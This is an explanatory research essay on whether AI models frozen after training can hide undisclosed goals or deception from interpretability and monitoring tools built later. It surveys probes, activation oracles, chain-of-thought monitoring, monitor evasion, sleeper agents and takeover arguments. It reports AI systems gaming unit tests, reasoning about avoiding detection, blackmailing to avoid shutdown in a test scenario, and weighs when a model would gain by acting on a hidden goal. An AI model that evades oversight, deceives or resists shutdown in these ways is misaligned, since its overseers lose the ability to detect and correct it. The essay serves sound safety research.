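# Can a trained model hide from detection tools invented after its training?

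## Testing a model with tools built after its training

An AI language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then leaves unchanged. Training may give the model a trait that nobody wanted, such as a goal it does not disclose, and may also make that trait hard to see. Both would happen before the weights stop changing, whereas researchers can keep inventing ways to look inside the model for as long as somebody keeps a copy. It is an open question whether this order of events gives researchers a reliable advantage.

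Suppose a company trains a model, freezes its weights in January, and releases it after every available test finds nothing wrong. In September, a research group invents a new kind of detector, and the company runs it on the January weights. If training taught the model to hide a trait, it did so without any contact with the new detector. A known tool is a detector that existed before the freeze and could have influenced training, while a later tool is one designed after the freeze.

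Actual practice comes close to this timeline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, with updates released as separate new versions. A chatbot that recalls a user's name or consults an uploaded file is looking up text, and its weights don't change. At least some companies also keep a model's weights after retiring it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The timeline would no longer hold if developers moved to continual learning, in which the weights keep changing as people use the model. The model people used in September would then differ from the one that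 finished training in January, and only a saved snapshot would preserve the original.

A model with frozen weights can still behave differently depending on its input, which could include a description of the September detector.

### What training can respond to

When a model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. These depend on the input and on the model's weights, which are the same for every input. An archive of the weights is therefore enough for a later examination, because the examiner can run the January model on any text and record its activations.

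In gradient-based training, the developer scores the model's output on an example, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the score, makes all of those changes together, and repeats the process many times. A detector can influence the weights if the developer includes its results in the score, or uses them to change the training data or choose which trained version to keep. Written descriptions of the detector in the training data might also influence the weights. The September detector could not have influenced training in January in any of these ways. It is still disputed whether training against January's tools can also hide a trait from September's.

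### The tools

CeSIA's *Evaluation Techniques*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, separates behavioural techniques, which study what a model does, from internal techniques, which study how it does it. In a behavioural test, people put the model in a situation and watch how it acts. For example, one simulation in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a Claude model will blackmail an engineer after it learns that the engineer plans to shut it down and receives information it could use as blackmail. However, a model that thinks the scenario is a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

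Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read this chain of thought. OpenAI expects it to be informative because training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a good answer. Unless training also penalises the reasoning itself, it gives the model no incentive to make that reasoning look better. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor that could read an agent's chain of thought, actions and outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert unit tests, the automatic checks that the agent's code had to pass.

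A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of whether the model is stating something it believes to be false. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the activations from one layer at one position in the text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also built larger probes that combine many layers and positions, using 163,016 labelled transcripts. To label the transcripts, someone has to decide in advance what the probe should look for.

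Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then works out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps.

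The newest tools describe activations in words. With an activation oracle, presented by Karvonen and colleagues in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a researcher inserts activations from the target model into a second model's prompt, adds a question and gets an answer, both in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, is a pair of models trained together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair is judged by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Both kinds of tool hallucinate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles. Natural language autoencoders tend to get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a particular king when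 the text mentions only his dynasty.

Researchers have already tested natural language autoencoders on a model trained before the tool existed. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and had used it as a practice target for auditors. With the new tool, an automated auditor uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that had implanted it. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. The new tool helped, but the auditor still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

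### Detection rates and base rates

Most detectors give each model a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the user picks. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the trait that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without the trait that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen model with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

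How far to believe an alarm depends also on the base rate, the share of models that have the trait before anyone tests them. Take 1,000 models, of which 20 have a hidden goal (a base rate of 2%), and a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 18 of the 20, and also 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, about 27%. If 500 of the 1,000 models had a hidden goal, the same detector would raise 475 alarms and 450 of them would be real, about 95%. In general, with b for the base rate:

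share of alarms that are real = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

A clean result is informative too. In the first case, the detector passes 933 models and only 2 of them have a hidden goal, so a model that passes has about a 0.2% risk of having one, down from 2% before the test. But this assumes that the detector catches 90% of models like these, and successful concealment lowers that figure without the examiner knowing. When the examiner has only one January model, the base rate is also a judgement about how likely that model was to have a hidden goal before the test, which nobody has measured.

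A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the thresholds people would want to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks with email, shopping and payment applications, and labelled the runs in which an agent misreported what it had done. They replayed the transcripts through a separate open-weight model and trained a probe on that model's activations to detect explicit false claims. On runs by Gemini models, the probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with such claims. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37. Even these figures overstate the probe's performance, because the hits are per run but the false positive rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false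 alarm in more than half of honest 16-turn runs.

Researchers can only score a detector on cases where they know the answer. For hidden goals, they usually get these cases by training test models to have a known hidden trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their probes on eight test models that would each deny their goal when asked. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models and 0.63 on the worst. Seven of the eight came from a June 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving that had found probes ineffective, so here again a newer tool did well on older weights. But the probes had little advantage over a simpler method, which was to ask each model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

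### Where concealment comes from

Concealment here means anything that makes an unwanted trait harder to detect, whether the model intends it or training produced it. How much we can expect a later tool to detect depends on which of the two caused the concealment.

Often no process has hidden the trait, and it has simply gone unnoticed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Its scores were the same as if it had been seeking the coin, and no process had hidden the difference. A level with the coin somewhere else would be enough to reveal it. A later tool may well find a trait of this kind, but so may more thorough use of a known tool.

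Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach it to misbehave less, or to evade the monitor. Developers can do this by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought during training, since a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the chain of thought had been graded in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear sign that the chains of thought had become less revealing, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar incidents at Anthropic. In one, an error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training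 of Claude Mythos. This kind of pressure comes from the tools used during training, so a tool built later might still detect misbehaviour if it examines something the pressure did not change.

A model may also reason about being caught. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, Anthropic applied its natural language autoencoder, which produced descriptions of the model thinking about how to avoid detection. These descriptions can include fabricated details, so they are only evidence of what the model was thinking. Such a model could be wary of tests in general without having encountered a particular one. It is less clear that wariness would help against a tool that works on activations.

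Finally, a person may have planted the trait. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test model that worked the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. Under repeated questioning it denied having any hidden goal, and it revealed the goal only when given a password. Researchers had planted the goal to show the limits of questioning. A hostile developer could do the same and, unlike a training process, could follow detection research and plan for tools that nobody has built yet.

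### Later tools and held-out tools

A later tool is one that appeared after a model was trained, while a held-out tool is any detection method, old or new, that developers deliberately keep out of training so that they can use it for checking. OpenAI's policy makes chain-of-thought monitoring a held-out tool, although the technique is older than many of the models it applies to. Holding a tool out takes discipline, and developers sometimes fail. OpenAI discovered its own breaches only when it ran a new automated system, and by then the models were in public use. A later tool avoids this risk because a model trained in January can't have been trained against a detector invented in September. The protection covers only that model. Once the company uses the detector to guide the training of a successor, it is a known tool for the successor. A later tool also isn't necessarily a new kind of tool.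 A probe trained in September on fresh examples counts as later, but may still work much like the probes of the previous winter.

"Defender's advantage" already has another use in AI safety, though the phrase would also suit the benefit of moving last. Marius Hobbhahn, in *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), applied it to the claim that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, helps safety more than it helps anyone build more capable systems. The idea comes from biosecurity, where a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without helping attackers, while making a virus deadlier in order to study it creates a danger before it offers any protection. Hobbhahn's main reason is that people can act at once on what a good tool reveals, for example by switching off a dangerous model, whereas using the same insight to build a more capable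 model takes further work. That argument does not depend on whether the tool was built before or after training. Hobbhahn mentions concealment only in an aside, saying that the tools may not work on highly capable AIs "if they want to hide information".

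## Why a frozen model might be weak against later tools

Unlike Hobbhahn's argument, the case for later tools depends entirely on the order of events. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Training removes a sign of an unwanted trait only if something in training responded to that sign.
2. Nothing in training responded to the results of a later tool, because the tool did not exist yet.
3. A hidden trait that affects what a model does must leave some trace in its weights or activations.
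4. The examiner moves last, and the model cannot revise its weights in reply.

If all four premises are true, a trait that training hid from January's tools has left a trace that training did nothing to erase, and the company can look for it again with every new tool. The premises don't guarantee that any particular tool will find it. The September detector might examine the wrong part of the model, even if training did not target that detector.

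### How far the premises hold

The first premise rests on how gradient-based training works. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a particular probe gives a high score for deception. If the model keeps deceiving, the easiest change is probably one that defeats this probe and leaves most other signs of deception intact.

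But training can also remove signs by accident. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to prefer the less toxic of two replies. In one version, an ordinary text classifier chose the preferred replies, and no probe was used in training. Fresh toxicity probes fitted to the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 when a probe had chosen the replies and 0.992 when ten probes had chosen them together. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and call their results noisy. The classifier version also produced the fewest toxic replies, which may have given the fresh probes less to learn from. Even so, "only if" in the first premise looks too strong.

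The second premise is nearly true by definition. The fourth is too when applied to the weights, although the model's behaviour can still vary with its input.

A simple argument supports the third premise, that a hidden trait leaves a trace. If a model with a hidden goal ever behaves differently from one without it on the same input, the two must differ internally. But the difference could stay in the weights until the right input arrives. For example, a model that reveals its goal only after a password might have unremarkable activations on all other text. The argument also doesn't show that anyone could recognise the difference.

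Most of the evidence for recognisable traces comes from traits that researchers planted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model further on a narrow task leaves traces that people can read by comparing its activations with those of the earlier version. An examiner who has only the finished model can't make that comparison. Anthropic had success with probes on "sleeper agents", test models that behave well until a trigger appears in their input. It suspected that the signal was so prominent partly because of how researchers had inserted the trigger, and it left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

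The weakest premise depends on how the trait came to be hidden. If a trait went unnoticed, its signs did not have to be removed, and the uncertainty is about what kind of trace it leaves. The game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin was not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing, and a later tool would have to look for the trait itself.

When training has penalised a model for getting caught, the first of the argument's four premises is the weakest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours unaligned thoughts "that are harder to detect". The argument depends on those thoughts being harder to detect only for that one detector. If they are harder for detectors in general, later tools lose much of their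 advantage.

A model that reasons about being caught is also vulnerable because its reasoning leaves a trace. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes an AI that learns general ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive on its own, and ends up deceiving people by combining them. Its weights might then contain nothing that an examiner would recognise as a plan to deceive. The plan would appear in the activations only while the model was forming it, so the examiner would have to give the model a reason to form it while the tool was running.

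A hostile developer who plants a trait mainly threatens the second premise, by guessing in January roughly what September's detector will measure.

### What the examiner can do

The company can copy the January model as often as it likes and try a different tool on each copy. It can also reset a copy to its exact state before a question. Unlike a human suspect, the copy won't remember being asked, so an examiner can ask the same thing in many different ways without the model learning from its mistakes.

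There is also no deadline for studying an archived model. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field is understanding a single checkpoint (one saved version of a model), even if this takes a lot of time. An improved monitor can also find misbehaviour in the model's old logs that an earlier monitor missed. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists rechecking old logs as one measure for a company that has caught a model trying to escape.

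Most importantly, the examiner can read the activations and change them partway through a computation. One way to change them is steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Nanda describes steering a model so that it doesn't identify the situation as a test, and calls this "really useful". This could make behavioural tests more trustworthy, but steering may have other effects, so the steered model may not behave as the original would have.

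These advantages have limits. Outside researchers who can only send text to a model through its developer's website can't read or change its activations, or stop the developer from replacing it. Even with unlimited running time, guessing a password can take years. A password of ten random lower-case letters has about 141 trillion possibilities, so an examiner who tried a million a second would need more than four years to try them all. Reading the internals would be worthwhile mainly because it might make that search unnecessary.

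### The 2019 exchange

Researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether all this is enough to judge a model. That November, Matthew Barnett published "Will transparency help catch deception? Perhaps not" on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Barnett used "transparency" to mean any technique for looking inside a model.

Barnett argued that an overseer can't make sense of raw weights, so it needs a tool to turn them into a shorter description, which has to leave things out. He imagined a model that recognises cars and behaves well until it is used at night. The model contains a check for darkness, but the tool might reasonably omit it because such a check is also an ordinary part of recognising cars. Worse, a deceptive model that understood the tool could arrange its own workings so that the tool left out whatever mattered. Barnett thought it might be better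 to train an overseer to detect deception without a tool in between.

The argument about a model arranging its own workings requires the model to know about the tool while its weights can still change, so it doesn't apply to a detector invented after training. The argument about short descriptions still applies, because a check for darkness would look just as innocent after the detector was invented as it did before.

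Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that there was little hope of catching a fully deceptive model that was already working out how to fool the tools. Hubinger thought that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has already lost, and that the tools should instead guide training so that the model never becomes deceptive. Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, agreed that this could be far easier if deception develops gradually, since the tools would only need to catch it early.

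Barnett answered that Hubinger was probably wrong about arbitrary models, unless the model was much smarter than the examiner. Barnett argued that an overseer trained directly for the job, with access to the model's internals, would be very good at it. Rohin Shah then asked what data anyone would train such an overseer on, and why its skill would carry over from training examples to real models. The same question applies to today's detectors, because researchers mostly develop them on test models with planted traits.

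The disagreement is narrower than it looks. "Arbitrary" includes models that somebody built specifically to defeat inspection, and Hubinger's pessimism is easiest to defend for those. A January model from an ordinary training run is a much less extreme case, unless someone planted a trait in it. Barnett's exception also becomes less of a problem with time, because the January model will never become more capable, while its examiners get better tools and newer AI models to help them. This is less reassuring if millions of people are using the model in the meantime than if it is archived.

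Hubinger's proposal also has a drawback here, because a clean result from a tool is weaker evidence if that tool guided the training.

### Fitting a fresh probe

The simplest later tool is an existing kind of probe, refitted after training. Nanda says people can probably fit a new probe if the developer trained against a single fixed one. But if the developer refits the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, the result may be a model whose representations are hard to probe at all. Each time the model changes how it represents deception, the refitted probe finds the new representation, and training pushes against that one too. In a comment under the post, Nanda says that repeated refitting "will eventually break your ability to probe", because training then pushes against the model being probeable rather than against one particular probe.

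A developer who refits this way has in effect trained against a whole family of probes, which would include a linear probe from September.

Nanda offers all this as intuition, and the same post lists as an open question whether a fresh probe would work after training against a fixed one. Wehner and Fritz tested this in a second experiment. They trained Gemma on toxic comments, with a penalty based on the score of a fixed toxicity probe. Afterwards, the probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty. Fresh probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, compared with 0.958 without the penalty. Refitting therefore recovered all the performance lost to the penalty, but the loss was small. The old probes still worked well, and the model gave toxic replies 35% of the time instead of 38%, so this was an easy test for the fresh probes.

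Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tried something closer to real training. They used a probe to decide which of a model's replies would go to a careful labeller, who preferred the truth. A cheaper labeller, who tended to prefer lies that the probe had missed, judged the rest. They then trained the model on these judgements, so the probe influenced training without directly penalising anything. For Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, refitting the probe to the trained model's activations did not change the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected beyond the normal variation between runs.

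In that study, training had not made the models harder to probe, but the fresh probe missed about as many lies as the old one. The results suggest why fitting a new probe later may not be enough. The probes almost always ranked a lie above a truthful answer when the model had been told to lie. When the model lied without any instruction, they did little or no better than chance, although the researchers had only a small sample of such lies. Another probe fitted in September to the same kind of instructed lies would probably have the same blind spot, even if January's training hid nothing.

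### Several tools together

To stay hidden, a model must evade every tool that people try, so an examiner needs only one tool to succeed. This seems to give the examiner a large advantage, and its size can be calculated.

Suppose three later tools each catch 40% of models with a hidden goal. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given model with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they catch 78.4%. If they all miss the same models, together they catch 40%, the same as one tool alone.

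False alarms also accumulate. If each of three tools wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and these errors are independent, the probability that at least one tool flags a given harmless model is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The tools could easily miss the same models but flag different harmless ones, in which case using more tools would add false alarms without catching more hidden goals. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, 20 of which have a hidden goal, and counts a model as flagged if any tool flags it.

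| Tools | Hidden goals caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alarms that are real | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 8 | 49 | 14% | 1.3% |
| Three, all errors independent | 15.7 | 140 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Three, same misses, independent false alarms | 8 | 140 | 5% | 1.4% |

One successful detection is enough only if the examiner can tell it from a false alarm. Even if the tools' errors are independent, nine in ten alarms are false, and somebody has to investigate each one. The company could wait until two of the three tools agree. Under the same assumption, this would catch only 35% of the models with hidden goals, but about half of the alarms would be real.

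Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, they all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven methods and judged that many weaknesses were shared. Six of the methods, for example, depended on the model generalising safely from its safety training. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover detectors, but its advice applies to detectors too. A less reliable method that fails in different cases may be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the rest.

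Tools can share failures even when they work in different ways. Suppose that half of the models with hidden goals are easy to detect, and each tool catches 80% of them independently of the others, while the other half are so well concealed that no tool catches any. Each tool then catches 40% of all the models. Three tools together catch 49.6%, far below the 78.4% they would catch if their failures were independent across all the models, and even a hundred more tools of this kind could not raise the total above 50%. An examiner who knew only each tool's average score could not tell these two cases apart.

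The case for later tools therefore depends on whether they fail on the same models as earlier tools, and as each other. Training can't have responded to a tool invented after the model was frozen, but the tool may still share failures with others because they rely on the same signal, because researchers developed them on the same examples, or because training removed something they all need. Nanda is hopeful that non-linear probes might still work when linear ones stop working, and that activation oracles might still work when probes of every kind fail, but allows that everything could turn out to be fragile. Experiments have begun to measure how often training against one detector also weakens another, and computer security has a long record of attackers and defenders adapting to each other's methods.

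## Why concealment might hold against tools the model never met

A model could stay hidden from a detector invented after its training. Training might have altered something that many detectors measure, including the new one, so they all fail. The model might be cautious enough to behave well under any test, including tests it can't foresee. Or it might not yet have formed the plan the examiner is looking for.

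### When many tools rely on one trace

Suppose a model plans to mislead its user. The plan exists as some pattern in its activations, so a probe might give a high score, an activation oracle might mention the plan, and a suspicious sentence might appear in the chain of thought. Training against the probe might only stop the plan from raising that probe's score, and the other tools would still work. But training might instead change how the model represents the plan. Every tool that depended on the old representation would then get worse, and a tool invented later might never work well.

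If January's tool misses a plan, it is more likely that training disguised the plan itself. Suppose training disguises 30% of plans, any tool catches 60% of undisguised plans and 10% of disguised ones, and the tools' errors are otherwise independent. September's tool would then catch 45% of all plans, but only about 35% of those January's tool missed, because nearly half of the missed plans are disguised.

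Training can also weaken a tool without anyone training against it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI could expect to monitor models through their written reasoning. They measured this indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that predicted text better before any further training also solved problems better without written reasoning, as did models with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase control over written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

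The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a design called recurrent depth, which produces internal traces that are much less legible than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If January's model reasoned without writing its reasoning down, a better tool for reading chains of thought in September would have no additional text to analyze.

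However, reasoning that affects a model's behaviour must still pass through the activations, where a different kind of tool might find it. If a plan still affects behaviour, training can change only its form, and Nanda's point about the path of least resistance suggests that it is usually easier to hide the plan from one detector than from all of them.

Test models deliberately trained to hide from detectors show that broader concealment is possible. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) found that concealment could carry over to probes fitted after the weights were final, although it depended on the prompt naming the property being hidden and was weaker against stronger monitors. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that test models trained to hide from one type of detector largely failed to hide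 from other types, but warned that concealment that arose naturally might be less specific.

Given these results, a later tool could plausibly fail along with the earlier ones. They are also a reason to prefer a September detector that works differently from January's over one that is only newer. Because researchers trained these models to hide, the results don't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. That depends on how much spillover ordinary training produces.

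### Caution without foresight

To hide from tools invented after its training, a capable model only has to expect that people will keep testing it, which it could learn from what people have written about AI. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models will know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought." A model with a hidden goal might therefore settle on a policy during training of behaving well unless it is almost certain that misbehaving would succeed. This policy would protect it in any behavioural test that it suspected might be one, even if the test was designed later.

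The policy also restricts what the model can do. Suppose the model values success at G and getting caught at −L, compared with 0 for continuing to behave well, and believes it has a probability q of getting caught. Acting on its goal is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L, or equivalently q < G / (G + L).

If getting caught would be nine times as bad for the model as success would be good, it should act only when it estimates q, the chance of getting caught, at below 10%. A model that allows for unknown tools will estimate a higher q and act less often. If it can never rule such tools out, it may never act. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* accordingly treats it as an acceptable outcome if an AI never gets caught because no catastrophe occurs.

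This is only partly reassuring. The model might misjudge its chances and act anyway. It might also do smaller kinds of harm, such as careless work on a safety project, where getting caught would have few consequences for it because the failure would look like an honest mistake. And people lose the warning that a discovery would have given them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional company that never learns its well-behaved early model is misaligned, deploys a later model with too little care, and so makes an AI takeover possible.

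A further reply is that caution protects a model's outward behaviour from detection better than it protects its internal processing. To follow the policy, the model only has to choose the right actions. Hiding its reasons from someone who can read its thoughts is a different skill, and until recently models were bad at it even when those thoughts were in plain text.

Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested how well 13 models could control their reasoning in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*. They gave each model a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as thinking about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome", and counted how often it complied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance by at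 most 4 percentage points. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, according to OpenAI's March 2026 summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Following these instructions is only a stand-in for real concealment, but a model that can't avoid a single word would probably struggle to keep a whole plan out of its reasoning.

That gap narrowed within months. Forkast reports that control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors when told to, and concluded that auditing needs techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Reinforcement learning can raise or lower this control. Chen and colleagues saw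 one model's control fall by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics, whereas Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase it.

The reply therefore now rests mostly on activations. When Keenan and colleagues asked ordinary models to hide a property from probes, the models mostly failed. Ji-An (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, found that models can learn to report and control some of their activations, but can monitor only a small part of the whole. A September detector might read activations outside the model's control, even if the model expected a detector of some kind. This advantage could shrink, as it did for chains of thought.

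A model's caution may also expose it. If the model considers in each conversation whether it is safe to act, it has to represent that question, and a later tool could look for that representation. The model would leave less to find if it behaved well out of habit and only rarely thought about its other goal.

### A plan that does not exist yet

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes an AI that has no deceptive plan until circumstances make one useful. He argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. Whether deceiving people would help an AI reach its goal is a fact about the world, and training the AI to avoid deceptive thoughts does not change that fact. A good general problem-solver is good at discovering useful facts and acting on them.

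Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI trying to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers trained it against deception, and it now has internal mechanisms that shut down any thought resembling the start of a deceptive plan. The AI notices that some of its instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about this directly, so it treats the delays as a technical obstacle.

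The AI then uses habits that have worked on other problems. It simplifies the situation, looks for patterns in past results, and, when its thoughts keep stalling, restates the problem more abstractly. Each habit is harmless in itself, and the AI has often used it for honest work, but together they produce a plan that avoids the reviewers' scrutiny. The mechanisms against deception caused the stalling by repeatedly shutting down the AI's more direct thoughts. They don't respond to the abstract version because they learned to recognise deception only in its more familiar forms.

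According to Soares, developers can't solve this by training the habits away. An AI can do its job without obvious lies, but it can't do much without finding new combinations of useful ways of thinking. For the same reason, Soares thinks that an AI's good record while it is weak is little evidence of what it will do when it is more capable. A frozen model will not become more capable, but a harder problem or more time to think could still bring out a combination that no test had produced. Information that the model receives only after its weights are final might also contribute.

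Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely in its details, and offers no experiment. The case rests on the general argument, which readers disputed in the comments. One objected that the AI in the story cares about solving its engineering problem but has no comparable desire to be honest. An AI with both desires could use the same intelligence to notice and avoid plans that would mislead people. This would be a good answer for developers if they could instil such a desire, but it is less help to an examiner, who doesn't know whether they succeeded.

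Another commenter pointed out that deception is a relation between an AI and the people it deals with, so an AI can recognise it by its consequences. An examiner could do the same with a later tool, which might work out what the model is planning and check whether the plan would leave people believing something false, rather than look for thoughts that resemble lies. The model could not defeat such a tool just by restating the problem in abstract terms. But understanding a plan and its likely effects is far harder than scoring a pattern of activations.

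The examiner can invent new situations as well as new tools, and run copies of January's model in all of them. How well this works depends on how rarely the plan arises. Suppose it arises in one of every 10,000 situations in ordinary use. An examiner who tries 1,000 such situations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the plan, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If people then gave the model ten million tasks, it would form the plan about 1,000 times.

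Even a perfect detector of active plans could not improve these odds, because the model has no active plan in the other situations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a situation that nobody thought to include might never come up in testing. This is a reason to run later tools on the model's old logs as well, especially on cases where something went wrong.

The problem applies to behavioural tests as much as to internal ones. OpenAI built some of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra after training the model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The problem is also no worse for later tools than for known ones, because January's tools could not have found a plan that did not exist either. The September detector might at least detect the plan if it has since appeared.

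### A superintelligent model

Thane Ruthenis's *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022) makes the most extreme case against later tools. Ruthenis imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, that wants to defeat the tools its developers use to look inside it. Those tools would be complicated software that nobody could prove free of flaws, and they would have to take in information from the AI. Ruthenis argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit some flaw, so examining it would itself be dangerous, and concludes that developers have to align an AI before it becomes superintelligent.

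A commenter said this seemed to assume "an actual superintelligence" and not just a dangerously capable successor to current systems. Ruthenis agreed and said the point was only that, beyond some level of intelligence, nothing people do can put things right. Ruthenis added that developers might not notice when an AI reached that level. Another commenter expected much less intelligent systems to be dangerous first, which would make the essay's limiting case less important in practice.

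A third reader disputed the claim about software, arguing that people can build a narrow connection with no security flaws between an AI and a tool, and that this is much easier than securing the AI. The reader added that the process could leave people out, for example by having a machine cut the power whenever the tool detects a particular plan. Ruthenis agreed that this would be "pretty secure", but thought that a superintelligence would make sure the tool never detected the plan.

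That answer moves the dispute from whether the tool is secure to whether it can interpret the AI correctly, and Ruthenis assumes the tool would fail. The assumption may be right for a superintelligence, but it doesn't depend on whether the tool was invented before or after training, since a superintelligence would defeat January's tools too. And a January model that was not superintelligent when its training ended will not have become so by September.

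### Unreliable is not the same as useless

In a 2025 essay, Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, without assuming that a model would evade detection every time. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to very reliable safeguards. The essay was partly a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had argued that researchers might learn to understand AI systems' inner workings before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful, and had compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan.

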